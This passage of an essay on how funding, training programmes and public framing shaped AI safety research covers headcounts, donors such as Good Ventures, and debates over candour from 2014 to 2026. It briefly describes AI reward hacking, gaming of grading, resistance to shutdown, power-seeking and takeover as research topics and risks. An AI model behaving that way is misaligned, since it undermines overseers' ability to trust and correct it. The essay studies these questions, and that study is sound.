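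These numbers are rough. The analyst found the organisations with an AI research tool and estimated staff numbers from their websites. A researcher at Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI objected that it had about 18 people in technical safety, not the 10 listed. Another commenter, at Cambridge's Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, thought perhaps a quarter of its 25 listed staff worked on the relevant questions. The technical list includes Apart Research twice. It also leaves out academics who work on safety without calling it that, and several Chinese institutes.

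Such errors could easily reverse the ranking of interpretability and evaluations. They are unlikely to explain the 60 to 1 ratio of interpretability to lock-in, though part of that ratio comes from comparing a method (interpretability) with a threat model (lock-in). Some of the 122 interpretability researchers may also be working against lock-in by looking for hidden loyalties in models.

The *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* divides the field more finely. It estimates that 100 to 200 people try to reverse-engineer the internal workings of models and that 50 to 100 study sparse coding, a technique for breaking a model's activity into recognisable concepts. By its count, only three people work on a mathematical programme called the learning-theoretic agenda. Many of its ranges are too wide for comparisons, such as its estimate of 5 to 50 people for AI control.

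Its count of evaluation papers is more informative about threat models, because here some of the categories are named after a danger.

| Type of evaluation | Papers |
|---|---|
| General capabilities | 34 |
| Acting autonomously on long tasks | 13 |
| Awareness of itself and its situation | 11 |
| Biological and chemical weapons | 6 |
| Progress towards human-level generality | 5 |

Researchers published about twice as many papers on autonomy as on weapons, and almost twice as many on self-awareness. Both topics matter most to people who fear losing control of AI. Security may explain some of the difference, since a laboratory that discovers how a model helps someone make a pathogen has good reason not to publish the details. Weapons tests also need biologists and chemists, whereas anyone with access to a model can ask it whether it is being tested. Even so, the count fits poorly with the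 idea that researchers follow the scenarios officials find easiest to accept, because weapons would then have the most papers.

### How newcomers find a subject

Many of these researchers entered the field through programmes that the same few donors support. *The case for AI safety capacity building work*, which concerns Coefficient Giving's grants for training and recruitment, describes a survey that asked people to name the four most important influences on their careers. In 2023, 60% of respondents named at least one programme or organisation that the funder's team supported. A quarter named a university group, 20% named 80,000 Hours and 12% named effective altruism conferences. The figures are more convincing because respondents had to think of the answers themselves. But the funder was measuring the success of its own grants, and the sample presumably excluded people whom a university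 group had permanently put off the field.

*Building the field of AI safety* attributes much of the field's growth to deliberate recruitment and training, and credits the small team that runs courses at BlueDot Impact with helping thousands of people learn about the subject. 80,000 Hours considers how neglected a problem is when comparing it with others, so its advice should send some readers towards unpopular risks. Whether they can follow that advice depends on what training is available to them.

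The best-known research programme, MATS, pairs newcomers with experienced mentors for about six months. *Math for AI safety* (2026), an invitation to mathematicians, recommends MATS and a similar programme, SPAR, as ways into a first project. In such programmes, newcomers choose from the subjects that established researchers already study. Suppose, as an invented example, that every researcher trains one newcomer a year and that all the newcomers stay. After a year, interpretability would grow from 122 people to 244 and lock-in from two to four, so interpretability would still be 61 times as large. Apprenticeship can therefore preserve an early imbalance long after the original reason for it has been forgotten.

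*Math for AI safety* encourages mathematicians to pick a problem "whose language already feels like home" and begin with the simplest interesting case. This advice is sensible, and Myers's estimates of what it costs to move scientists to unfamiliar topics suggest that it will attract more mathematicians than an appeal to duty would. But following it means choosing problems by how well they fit existing skills, regardless of how severe the danger is.

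Campos and Schiff explain why donors had so much influence over training. AI safety had no degrees and few established researchers, so funders had to support people without the usual evidence of ability. They paid for online courses, programmes such as MATS, and forums where people could share research without formal peer review. According to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity*, researchers who built their own intellectual ecosystem escaped academia's drawbacks but perhaps also lost some of its strengths. On a forum, they could share papers on suffering risks that a journal's reviewers might have rejected out of hand. But a newcomer who depends on a small circle for training, publication and money has strong reasons to share its priorities.

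The most detailed study of that circle is *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024), by the information scholar Shazeda Ahmed and her colleagues. They argue that several overlapping groups have merged into one "epistemic community", whose members share values and ways of producing knowledge. Many of its ideas come from effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with money and careers. The researchers examined the community's career advice and web forums, forecasting, research papers and prize competitions, and they conclude that these activities reinforce one another. A student might read Bostrom's *Superintelligence* in a campus group, follow the debate on a forum, then take a job at an AI company and read safety papers from the same forum.

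In *AI Safety with Shazeda Ahmed*, an interview on the Overthink podcast, Ahmed said the recruits she and her colleagues studied came mostly from computer science, engineering, mathematics and statistics, with some from physics and philosophy. They had read the same few books, including *Superintelligence*, Toby Ord's *The Precipice* and William MacAskill's *What We Owe the Future*. They posted research on forums and quickly built on one another's work. Students then asked their universities for courses on alignment, while donors funded research through established bodies such as the US National Science Foundation.

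Each of these activities suits some threat models better than others. A forum accepts almost any subject. A forecasting platform needs questions that can be settled within a few years, so it suits predictions about what models will be able to do but hardly suits predictions about suffering in the distant future. Prizes go to work that judges can compare. A contest on adversarial robustness, which means resisting inputs designed to fool a model, would be much easier to judge than one on preventing permanent dystopia. The FTX Future Fund, a large donor until the cryptocurrency exchange behind it went bankrupt in November 2022, gave $30,000 for prizes on adversarial robustness.

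The study is qualitative, and it describes how ideas spread better than it measures the effect of any course or prize. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) draws on it to warn about monoculture, noting the community's close networks, shared jargon and reliance on reputation, and proposes that researchers publish more of their evidence so that outsiders can challenge it. That would help outsiders find mistakes in existing work, but it would do less for subjects that nobody in the community has taken up.

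Ahmed, also a critic of the field, said in UCLA DataX's *7 Questions With Shazeda Ahmed* that work premised on human-level AI receives far more funding than work on the everyday harms that AI already causes. Her complaint is nearly the opposite of the one made by people who worry about suffering risks. From her point of view, takeover is the strange scenario that attracted too much money, and suffering risks are an even stranger part of the same movement. Her account fits the idea that takeover only had to be palatable to a small circle of people who had read the same books, some of whom went on to run training programmes and give away money.

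But those books do not explain why lock-in remained such a small research area. *What We Owe the Future* has a whole chapter on it, so recruits who read the book had met the idea in a form their community respected. Three years after the book came out, the technical headcount listed two people working on lock-in.

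## How AI risk was presented to researchers and the public, 2014 to 2026

People who worry about advanced AI have twice changed how they describe the danger. In 2015 and 2016, they began to talk about robust systems and accidents instead of superintelligence. From 2023, many of them spoke more openly about extinction. If presentation shapes research, research topics should have changed after each shift. But AI also changed a great deal in both periods, so the effect of the wording is hard to isolate.

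### A familiar argument from an Oxford philosopher

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Brian and Sabine Atkins founded the Singularity Institute in 2000 to bring about smarter-than-human AI as quickly as possible, assuming that greater intelligence would lead to greater morality. According to Bourgon's *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* (2024), Yudkowsky decided this assumption was completely wrong. Around 2003 the institute, now MIRI, began working on how to give AI systems goals that people would want them to have.

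Holden Karnofsky heard about AI risk in 2007, the year he co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell. He went on to lead Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), so few people have had more influence on the field's funding. In *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind* (Open Philanthropy, 2016), he acknowledges that reputation affected his judgment. He found the subject fascinating and could see why someone might think it important, but many of the people he spoke to thought MIRI's views "wacky" and "silly", and no impressive expert endorsed them. He concluded that experts probably had strong counterarguments and weren't bothering to make them. In 2012 he published his own guess at one, that future AI would work as a tool that people consult and would not pursue goals of its own.

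In 2013 Karnofsky moved to San Francisco and got to know people who worked in machine learning. He learned that most of their colleagues had no concrete counterargument to concerns about AI risk. They weren't interested in the subject, or avoided it for fear of looking unserious.

In 2014, the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence*. Karnofsky had skimmed it beforehand and found it clearer and more careful than MIRI's work, but he thought it made much the same case, so he expected AI researchers to ignore or pan it. Instead, public figures praised it, and Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard AI textbook, agreed that there was a "value alignment problem". Karnofsky found the critics unconvincing, and none of them used his argument about tools.

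Bostrom's scenario was as extreme as MIRI's, so a milder message is unlikely to explain the success of his book *Superintelligence*. He was a more careful writer with a post at Oxford, and respectable people soon took his side. Respectability therefore influenced Karnofsky, a major funder, by changing what he thought was true. In 2011 he would have sincerely said that there were probably good reasons not to fund this work, so comparing his beliefs with his spending would have shown no sign that palatability mattered.

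Karnofsky resolved that when an odd idea fails to catch on, he would be quicker to suspect that experts had ignored it rather than refuted it. This should help people who study suffering risks. But he also resolved to give more weight to arguments that were popular among effective altruists, which helps only the ideas that community already takes seriously.

### The Puerto Rico letter

In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a new non-profit, held a conference on AI's future in Puerto Rico. *AI Leaders Sign Open Letter* (Galef, 2015) announced the resulting letter on January 11. CSER, a Cambridge centre that studies existential risk, reported in *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015) that the first signatories included over 70 AI scientists and safety researchers. More than 11,000 people have now signed.

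The Future of Life Institute's open letter, *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), is short and cheerful. The signatories ask for research on making AI "robust and beneficial", mention the possible eradication of disease and poverty, and want to avoid "potential pitfalls". The letter does not contain the words "extinction" or "superintelligence". Yudkowsky and Bostrom signed it, and so did Yann LeCun, who ran Facebook's AI laboratory.

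The attached research agenda, Russell, Dewey and Tegmark's *Research priorities for robust and beneficial artificial intelligence* (2015), was much less mild. It opens with jobs, driverless cars, autonomous weapons and privacy, but its second half covers nearly all of MIRI's technical concerns, including systems that resist shutdown or gather resources, and ways to contain an untrusted AI. Russell and his co-authors defend this work by comparing it to home insurance, which is worth buying even if the house probably won't burn down.

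A researcher could sign the letter without accepting any of that, and Karnofsky did not read it as a clear endorsement of *Superintelligence*. He learned more from reports of the conference, which persuaded him that experts did not have strong, unstated counterarguments. Within months, Elon Musk gave the Future of Life Institute $10 million, according to Campos and Schiff, and Open Philanthropy helped fund the institute's call for research proposals. Karnofsky worried that the attention had made the field less neglected, and so a worse use of his money.

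### Accidents in machine learning

The most complete change in presentation came in June 2016. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), most of whom worked at Google Brain or OpenAI, described the subject as *accidents*, meaning unintended and harmful behaviour that comes from poor design. They wrote that people can discuss accidents productively without invoking extreme scenarios, and that invoking them can lead to "unnecessarily speculative discussions that lack precision".

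"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (2016) illustrated its five problems with an office-cleaning robot. The robot might knock over a vase because that is faster (side effects), or cover up a mess instead of cleaning it up (reward hacking). People can't check all of its work, so it has to behave well with little feedback (scalable oversight). It shouldn't put a wet mop in an electrical socket while trying out ways to clean (safe exploration), and habits learned in an office might be dangerous in a factory (distributional shift).

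Several of MIRI's concerns survived in this form, as a comparison with the 2015 agenda shows.

| Earlier concern | Research agenda, 2015 | *Concrete Problems*, 2016 |
|---|---|---|
| Goals that miss what people want | The difficulty of "aligning" AI values with human ones | Side effects and reward hacking |
| An AI that takes control of its own reward | A likely problem for very capable systems | A robot that disables its vision so that it finds no mess |
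| Resistance to shutdown | A research topic of its own | An aside |
| Gathering resources and influence | A natural subgoal for many systems | A robot that should not carry water into a room full of electronics |
| Intelligence explosion | A closing topic, alongside experts' scepticism | Absent |
| Threat to humanity | A quotation from a Stanford project | A remark that extreme scenarios are unnecessary |

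Amodei and colleagues credited MIRI with earlier work on some of these problems, but placed it in a "Futurist Community" that worked at a more philosophical level. This is boundary-work of the kind Gieryn described, but the distinction was accurate because MIRI's researchers were not running experiments on neural networks. Amodei and colleagues also justified their approach by arguing that practical work on present systems would probably help against both near and distant risks.

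Bostrom had other worries that appear in neither document. *Superintelligence* discusses "mind crime", in which an AI creates huge numbers of conscious simulations and harms them, and a "singleton", a single power that could decide the world's future. Readers today would classify these as concerns about digital minds and value lock-in. No experiment on a cleaning robot would help researchers study either, so embarrassment may not be why they were left out.

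### Wording or deep learning

Research followed the 2016 paper. Campos and Schiff call it seminal and count it as part of OpenAI's empirical research, which they say was one of the main things that brought AI safety into mainstream academia. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024) still calls the 2016 list of problems commonly cited, but it tests three of them against real cases and finds that existing frameworks leave out important aspects.

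Deep learning could explain much of this even if the wording had no effect. Amodei and colleagues point to the growing promise of reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error from rewards. Some of the problems they describe make sense only for such systems. An agent may also need to be quite sophisticated before it can cheat on its reward dangerously, which they suggest may be why so few people had studied the subject. Karnofsky lists deep learning as a separate reason for changing his mind. It persuaded him that agents might be easier to build than tools, and that understanding how the resulting systems worked would be extremely hard.

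The later history of the topics that the 2016 paper played down suggests that deep learning did more than softer language to draw researchers to AI risk. Governments and companies now test for deception and power-seeking as standard practice, although both sound more sinister than the paper's example of a broken vase. Researchers took up these topics once they had models that could plausibly deceive or seek power. If softer language had been the main attraction, the topics should have stayed marginal.

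However, new technology does not explain why machine learning researchers in 2013 were afraid to be seen discussing the subject, or why an open letter left out what its attachment included. Most likely, deep learning made the experiments possible and the new wording made them respectable. Nobody knows how many researchers would have entered the field without the new wording.

According to Campos and Schiff, power also shifted in 2015 and 2016, away from MIRI and towards a group around Karnofsky, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano. Amodei and Christiano both co-wrote the 2016 paper. This group thought that alignment was less difficult than MIRI did and that AI would improve gradually. They therefore had less reason than Yudkowsky to talk about sudden doom to any audience.

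### Which argument did people believe?

By 2019 the arguments had changed along with the vocabulary. According to Adamczewski (2019), in *A shift in arguments for AI risk*, Bostrom's case was that alignment is the source of the danger, that AI capabilities will jump suddenly, and that an existential catastrophe is therefore likely. This case depends on the sudden jump, because without it no single system could easily overpower all the others, and people could learn from the mistakes of weaker systems before a strong one arrived.

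Christiano and Katja Grace argued that, even without a sudden jump in AI capabilities, human values will gradually lose their influence if AI systems spread through the economy before anyone has solved alignment. Others emphasised misuse, war between great powers, or competition that erodes what people value. Adamczewski found that these newer arguments were generally less detailed than the older one, which relied on a sudden jump, and that the risks unrelated to alignment were rarely existential in scale. It was also not always clear which argument motivated people.

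A suspicious reader might conclude that the community had chosen its cause first and was now trying out arguments for it, but people who replied to the essay had more innocent explanations. One thought that some people had always worried mainly about misuse, and that the community now included more of them. Another believed that many supporters had never thought a sudden jump likely, only worth preparing for. The lack of detail is also weak evidence for the suspicion, since most new arguments are less detailed than one that fills a book. It would be stronger evidence if people had argued in public for views they didn't hold in private.

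### The return of extinction

The Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement of 2023 mentioned extinction, which the Puerto Rico letter had left out. The chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it, along with hundreds of scientists and other public figures. Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, had advised colleagues seven years earlier to leave extreme scenarios out of discussions of AI risk.

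The statement is blunt about the outcome but gives no mechanism, date or remedy, so strictly speaking it contains no threat model. People who feared engineered pandemics could therefore sign it alongside people who feared a takeover. This probably helped it collect signatures, much as the vagueness of "pitfalls" had helped in 2015.

MIRI had not expected the public to be so receptive. Bourgon, its chief executive, reports that an article by Yudkowsky calling for a worldwide moratorium was the most visited page on *Time*'s website for a week. When the US Senate held a forum on AI, Senator Chuck Schumer opened it by asking the participants how likely they thought doomsday was. Bourgon also says that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 impressed some of MIRI's staff more than they had expected. The models had presumably impressed senators as well, so candour can't be the only reason for the new mood.

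### The charge of hiding beliefs

In *Lying is Cowardice, not Strategy* (October 2023), Leahy and Alfour of the AI company Conjecture accused much of the AI safety community of dishonesty. They said they kept meeting people who wanted AI progress to stop but considered that infeasible, and so publicly supported something milder to keep their influence. Their main example was responsible scaling policies, in which AI companies promise to test their models and hold back if they can't manage the dangers. They described Christiano's silence as the most conspicuous.

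Part of this argument is sound even if nobody lied, because when everyone asks only for what seems feasible, officials may infer that nobody wants more. Leahy and Alfour complained that people kept telling them they were a minority, and that Amodei had described a moratorium as the most extreme version of an extreme position. Some moderates felt trapped by the Overton window, the range of opinions that people consider acceptable to voice. Leahy and Alfour told them that they were the window themselves.

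The accusation of lying is much weaker. Christiano replied that he had never hidden his views. He often said that building AI later and more slowly would reduce the risk, usually adding that this would have serious drawbacks and require clearer evidence of danger. Ryan Greenblatt, who was friendly with several of the groups under attack, pointed out that many of the accused did not hold the belief they were supposedly hiding, because they thought good policies short of a pause would bring the risk below 10%. Another commenter observed that someone who wants a $20 minimum wage can honestly campaign for $15. At the time, a campaign truck was circling the British Parliament with a video in which Christiano gave a 10–20% chance of an AI takeover. The campaign's director also worked at Conjecture.

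### MIRI stops leading with research

MIRI changed its work to suit its message more than anyone else did. It began new engineering-heavy research in 2017 and admitted in 2020 that this had largely failed. In January 2024, Bourgon announced that policy and communications would probably take priority over research, because technical solutions were unlikely to arrive in time and governments now seemed more willing to listen. MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) called public communication and policy change the institute's "new top priority".

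In *MIRI 2024 Communications Strategy*, Duleba (2024) wrote that MIRI aimed to persuade the major powers to shut down frontier AI development. Several people had advised her to be more diplomatic and not to waste credibility on sounding weird. She replied that many organisations already took that approach, and that many of their staff agreed with MIRI in private but repeated a "watered-down version" in public. Duleba also declined to build demonstrations of frightening AI behaviour, arguing that it would be too late by the time anyone could demonstrate the worst capabilities. MIRI therefore relies on argument, while researchers in the field mostly ask for experiments.

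At MIRI, plain speech about AI risk partly replaced research. MIRI (2024) later described its alignment work as "much less than before" and reported a new technical governance team. A dissenting note in Bourgon's announcement argued that research was still MIRI's comparative advantage, and that government science advisers needed technical arguments more than the public needed philosophical ones. One reader feared that MIRI would gain little political influence and only discourage people from technical work.

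### Courage and its critics

Nate Soares made the most detailed case for candour in 2025, in MIRI's *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*. He describes a dinner with an elected official where he urged the other guests to speak their minds. The boldest of them suggested that AI might help Iran make nuclear material. The official replied that their own worry was superintelligence wiping everyone out, perhaps starting within three years.

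Soares reports that he and Yudkowsky sought early reactions to their book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, from seven national security professionals. Five gave strong praise, one gave a qualified statement and one had no time. This is better evidence than most book endorsements because Soares says how many people they asked. Although the book had many famous admirers, most people who worked in AI declined to comment, as did most elected officials. The members of Congress who praised it privately would not do so publicly.

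The argument was about SB 1047, a California bill that would have more or less required AI companies to file annual safety reports. The legislature weakened and passed it, but the governor vetoed it in 2024. One of the drafters thought a slightly milder bill might have survived. Soares drew the opposite lesson. Politicians had taken the bill for an attempt by big companies to keep out competitors, and he thinks this was natural, because people who really expected everyone to die would be unlikely to ask only for annual reports.

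A critic in the LessWrong discussion of *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* asked who would have switched from opposing the bill to supporting it because it was stronger, since the AI companies and investors who lobbied against it surely would not have. Soares answered that, as far as he could remember, he had expected his version to be less likely to pass but better for the public debate. The two were therefore partly arguing about different goals. A legislator with one bill to pass has more reason to be cautious than a writer who hopes to change what legislators will consider in five years.

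According to one summary in the same discussion, Soares objects when people who fear a race to superintelligence talk about AI-enabled bioweapons because they think listeners will accept that more readily. He argues that this wastes the listener's attention, may make them suspicious, and can alienate people who already share the larger fear. These objections are plausible for advocates whose real worry is takeover, but someone who worries most about bioweapons is being candid in talking about them.

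Some people also defend caution for reasons unrelated to the next bill. One commenter compared calls to stop AI with those of Iranian leftists who confidently said that the Shah's regime should end, and who were right about the regime but did not foresee what would replace it. Nielsen (2025), in *ASI existential risk*, argues that many people dismiss existential risk altogether because they find rogue superintelligence implausible, although the deeper danger is the power that such technology would give to anyone. In 2026, after a violent attack whose alleged perpetrator had reportedly posted in the protest group PauseAI's online chat, Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* suggested that such an attack may have been a foreseeable result of how the community had raised the alarm. PauseAI condemned the violence. An isolated attack can't show that candour is a mistake, but Soares's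 endorsements do not measure this kind of harm.

In *The Spectre haunting the "AI Safety" Community*, Alfour (2026) argues that both camps overrate persuasion. In his experience, most officials have never heard of extinction risk from AI, so organisations concerned about respectability are worrying about objections nobody has yet raised.

### Takeover becomes an ordinary subject

By 2026, people inside the AI companies were giving the warnings. In July, more than 1,100 AI company employees signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, which asked the US government to support international work on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. In September, Amodei called for a slowdown. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), he proposed mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, government power to block risky training, and a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before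 a much stronger model helps build the next one. He still opposes a general pause.

*AI leaders beg* (Axios, December 2026) reports that Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk had backed the September call, and that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, dismissed the November plan as "regulatory capture". Soares had blamed the same suspicion about SB 1047 on the bill's timid presentation. Amodei was much less timid and still met that suspicion, though he also runs a company that might benefit from the rules.

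Christiano went further at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November. Forbes Australia, in *'Sock puppets'* (November 2026), quotes him as seeing "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". He was concerned that training rewards models for high scores rather than for helping people, and that they are learning to game the grading. He was presenting this problem, known as reward hacking, as a route to takeover. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), which he co-wrote, had listed it as one of five problems and illustrated it with a robot that hides from people so that they can't point out new messes.

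Scientists and chief executives can now talk about AI takeover in public without losing their standing. The critic of Soares thought that opinion in Washington had moved almost entirely because AI had improved, and this is probably closer to the truth than the view that braver speech changed it. Yudkowsky had been making much the same argument about takeover for about twenty years, and it spread when the models became impressive. By 2023, Christiano had also already given a substantial probability of takeover, so his later warning seems to reflect growing alarm more than new honesty.

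Power concentration has gained some attention at the same time. The Future of Life Institute's 2015 letter did not mention superintelligence. In September 2025 the institute called for a prohibition on developing it, and in March 2026 it published a declaration against concentrating power in unaccountable institutions. A writer on the Effective Altruism Forum asked why longtermists focus so much less on extinction than they did a decade ago. The writer saw a similar move towards power concentration and suspected that some of the reasons were sociological.

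Suffering risks have benefited much less from the new frankness about AI risk. *Varieties of Doom* argues that the word "doom" blends several outcomes, some of them worse than death, and makes people seem to agree more than they do. An advocate who says "doom" can therefore mean astronomical suffering without listeners noticing. Amodei's waiting period, if governments adopted it, would also help some research more than others. Researchers on every threat model would get the same extra weeks, but far more people work on interpretability than on lock-in.

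## One funder's stated reasons: Good Ventures and digital minds

In June 2024 Dustin Moskovitz, the main donor to AI safety, spent hours on the Effective Altruism Forum answering questions about subjects his foundation would not support.

### What Good Ventures decided

Good Ventures announced that it would stop funding "a handful of sub-causes", which made up less than 5% of its yearly giving and less than 10% of any one focus area. By default, it would also not enter new fields in the near term. It said rapid expansion had "stretched us too thin", because each new subject took its leaders' time and energy. It added that the decision was its own, not Open Philanthropy's, and did not reflect the value of the grantees' work, and that it was very likely passing up significant opportunities to do good.

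Alexander Berger, Open Philanthropy's chief executive, shared the statement on the forum and apologised to the grantees. He gave the example of research on whether digital minds could matter morally, a field that his staff had wanted to explore but Good Ventures declined to start funding. Neither statement listed the sub-causes that Good Ventures was leaving, but readers worked out that they included the welfare of wild animals and of invertebrates such as farmed shrimp.

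### Moskovitz's reasons

Oliver Habryka runs Lightcone Infrastructure, the organisation behind the online forum LessWrong, and had lost funding himself. He suspected that "limited capacity" was a euphemism. He thought Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, might not consider the subjects valuable, and guessed that they also wanted to avoid anything that would hurt their reputation or was "weird" enough to harm them in other ways.

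Moskovitz replied that he thought all the subjects were valuable, at least in expectation. He called the guess about reputation and weirdness basically right, but said the harm extended to the whole effective altruism movement as well as to him and Tuna. He wrote that work on digital minds encourages the idea that AI safety is about machines becoming conscious ("Terminator scenarios"), when that is only one of many ways AI could cause a catastrophe.

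He later took this answer back because readers kept summarising it as a concern about public relations. He had understood Habryka's "weird" to cover more than reputation, and he complained that people ignored his other reasons. He said that energy, attention, tolerance for stress and political influence were scarcer than money, and that he used up some of them on nearly every cause. He was anxious about retribution for his political work. He had thought for a long time about funding insect welfare instead of help for chickens, cows or pigs, and still wasn't convinced. He also felt responsible for whatever his money paid for, and had disagreed with too many results to rely on Open Philanthropy's judgment.

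The Terminator remark is about palatability, though Moskovitz preferred another term. He was afraid that one threat model would change how people heard another. His shortage of energy is harder to classify. Defending a subject repeatedly takes more energy than funding one nobody questions, so low palatability may have caused part of the shortage. But the insect example is mostly about conviction, and a donor who isn't convinced has a reason to say no that is separate from palatability.

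Judging by his other comments, he probably thought digital minds mattered. He included them in the circle of moral concern, said the field needed little money at that stage, and hoped another donor would fund it and take on the work of explaining it. He felt "more than fully occupied with AI Safety" at Good Ventures.

If Moskovitz only wanted to avoid being seen as the funder, he could have given the money to an independent body to distribute. He had once proposed something like this, but his team told him it was naive to think critics would accept the excuse. Many people in San Francisco had already blamed him for supporting Chesa Boudin, a controversial district attorney, because of a 2019 grant to a group that backed Boudin in later years. The grant was for unrelated work, and Moskovitz hadn't voted for Boudin. This weakens the use of a donor's willingness to give through intermediaries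 as a test for palatability, since a donor who expects critics to trace the money will refuse to give that way too.

His caution may also have been right. Suppose a foundation gives $100 million a year to AI safety and considers adding $3 million for digital minds, where each dollar does as much good. If the addition leads people to take AI safety less seriously and makes the $100 million 4% less effective, the foundation loses the equivalent of $4 million to gain $3 million. These figures are invented, and nobody in the discussion had measured the real effect. One commenter pointed out that the previous year's bad press had mostly concerned things Good Ventures still funded, particularly existential risk from AI. Another said that even highly educated friends found spending money on the welfare of future AI minds very strange. Experts may find it less strange, since a majority in Field's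 survey thought that AI welfare may matter.

### How far the caution spread

Habryka thought the written policy understated the change. According to him, Good Ventures had ruled out certain methods, associations and conclusions as well as dropping some subjects, so an organisation could lose its grant for good AI safety work because of something else it did. Lightcone was his main example. He also thought AI Impacts, the group behind the large surveys of AI researchers, might lose Open Philanthropy's support because it wanted to think about AI sentience. If he was right, the policy discouraged work on digital minds even at organisations that would have paid for it with other donors' money.

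Moskovitz partly accepted this. He said that he couldn't know every grantee, that "broad strokes" had been necessary, and that he would rather "leave potential value on the table" than remain responsible for the rationalist community around LessWrong. He also acknowledged a chilling effect, relying on Habryka's description of how people felt, and said he had not intended it and would try to reduce it.

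In *Bandwidth Rules Everything Around Me* (2025), a podcast interview, Habryka said that caution could grow as it passed down an organisation. Open Philanthropy's staff had too little contact with Good Ventures to argue for exceptions, he said, so a project had to be *obviously* safe for the donor's reputation, not merely safe. The hosts called the episode one-sided. Open Philanthropy declined to take part but sent a written response, which the hosts read out at the end. In the discussion of the episode, a listener objected that Moskovitz had repeatedly rejected this focus on his reputation. Habryka answered that Moskovitz had disputed particular misreadings but confirmed the general picture, and both descriptions fit the thread.

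Luke Muehlhauser, who worked on Open Philanthropy's AI governance grants, gave a milder account in *lukeprog's quick takes*. Habryka had claimed that Open Philanthropy would fund no policy work even slightly right of centre. Muehlhauser confirmed that Good Ventures did not consider itself the right funder for some right-of-centre AI policy advocacy, but said the limits were much narrower than Habryka claimed. He said his team recommended such projects to other donors and was short of promising projects, not money. Habryka replied that Good Ventures still supplied about 95% of the giving that Open Philanthropy influenced, which Muehlhauser denied.

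In the same exchange, Habryka also argued that advisers who must stay on good terms with a donor will probably judge projects less accurately wherever the donor has strong feelings about reputation, because nobody can keep disagreeing with the person who provides nearly all the money. If so, asking grantmakers in private how valuable a subject is would not reveal what they would have thought without that pressure, because their opinions would already have changed. He offered no evidence that this had happened to estimates about digital minds.

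Complaints about funders' influence predate Moskovitz's change of policy. In 2021 Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp wrote *Democratising Risk*, a critique of the way much of the field studies existential risk. They reported that many effective altruists had generously helped improve drafts, but that others had tried to stop publication, largely for fear of offending funders. Senior scholars told them privately that people who criticised the movement's central figures could lose funding from sources such as Open Philanthropy. Cremer and Kemp said they didn't know whether the fear was justified.

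Muehlhauser later said that Open Philanthropy was happy to work with its own harsh critics. Habryka agreed that this seemed true of Open Philanthropy, but thought it much less true of Good Ventures. The scholars' fear could have affected research whether or not it was justified. The American sex researchers whom Kempner studied dropped projects even though the government had cancelled none of their grants. People in a field with one dominant donor have more reason to guess at that donor's wishes. Still, Cremer and Kemp's testimony about funders is second-hand, and it involves criticism of a movement, which a funder might dislike for reasons unrelated to how a threat model sounds.

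Moskovitz's silence about details probably made the guessing worse. He told the forum that any additional information became something to attack, and that he would "choose to be less legible instead". He later explained that he meant attacks from effective altruists, who wanted to argue about exactly where he had drawn the line. His silence was understandable after the reception he got, but other donors can't easily fill a funding gap if nobody has described it.

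### The money lost and the money that replaced it

Rethink Priorities gave the clearest account of the damage. Good Ventures had funded much of its work on shrimp and farmed insects over the previous 18 months, but ended that support. Rethink Priorities said the change had also cost it significant funding for research on digital sentience, though it called this estimate speculative. Other donors had replaced some of the money but had not made long-term commitments. The research continued, and *Digital Minds in 2025* reports that Rethink Priorities launched an AI Cognition Initiative that year.

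In May 2025, eleven months after the withdrawal, a Longview staff member announced a Digital Sentience Consortium of three other funders: Longview, The Navigation Fund and Macroscopic Ventures (zdgroff, 2025, *Digital sentience funding opportunities*). It offered research fellowships, career-change fellowships and money for applied projects. The Digital Minds Newsletter's *Digital Minds in 2025* calls this the first large-scale funding call specifically for such work.

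Another disagreement in the 2024 thread was about whether strange subjects attract donors. Habryka argued that they had drawn wealthy donors to the field in the first place, and named Jaan Tallinn, Vitalik Buterin and Jed McCaleb. Moskovitz found this hard to believe and thought that the movement's oddities were putting other funders off. McCaleb finances The Navigation Fund, and given its involvement, some rich people are evidently willing to pay for strange subjects. We can't tell from this how many others have stayed away because of them.

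### The reversal of October 2025

On October 1, 2025, Berger wrote that Good Ventures was now open to supporting work on digital minds that Open Philanthropy recommended. It would also consider, case by case, a wider range of right-of-centre AI policy work and a few smaller areas, such as broad research on humanity's future. He did not say why, but he added that none of this was a huge change in practice, because Open Philanthropy was working more with other donors.

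Several things could have changed Good Ventures' mind in those sixteen months.

| Possible cause | June 2024 | October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence that AI systems have experiences | No reliable test | Still no reliable test, but more research |
| Other donors | Good Ventures hoped that some would appear | Three funders had launched a joint programme |
| Standing of the subject | Moskovitz feared it would make AI safety look like science fiction | Anthropic employed an AI welfare researcher and published welfare findings |
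| Moskovitz's time and energy | Fully occupied with AI safety | Unknown |

New evidence about the risk is the least convincing explanation. In 2026 Longview still wrote that nobody had a reliable way to tell whether an AI system is sentient. Good Ventures had also turned away from shrimp, wild animals and digital minds at the same time, and later reopened digital minds and right-of-centre policy together. No discovery about AI consciousness could explain either combination. Both would make sense if the donor had become warier of awkward subjects in general and then relaxed, or had run short of time and later had more of it. The return to policy work had an additional explanation, since Republicans had won control of the US government in between.

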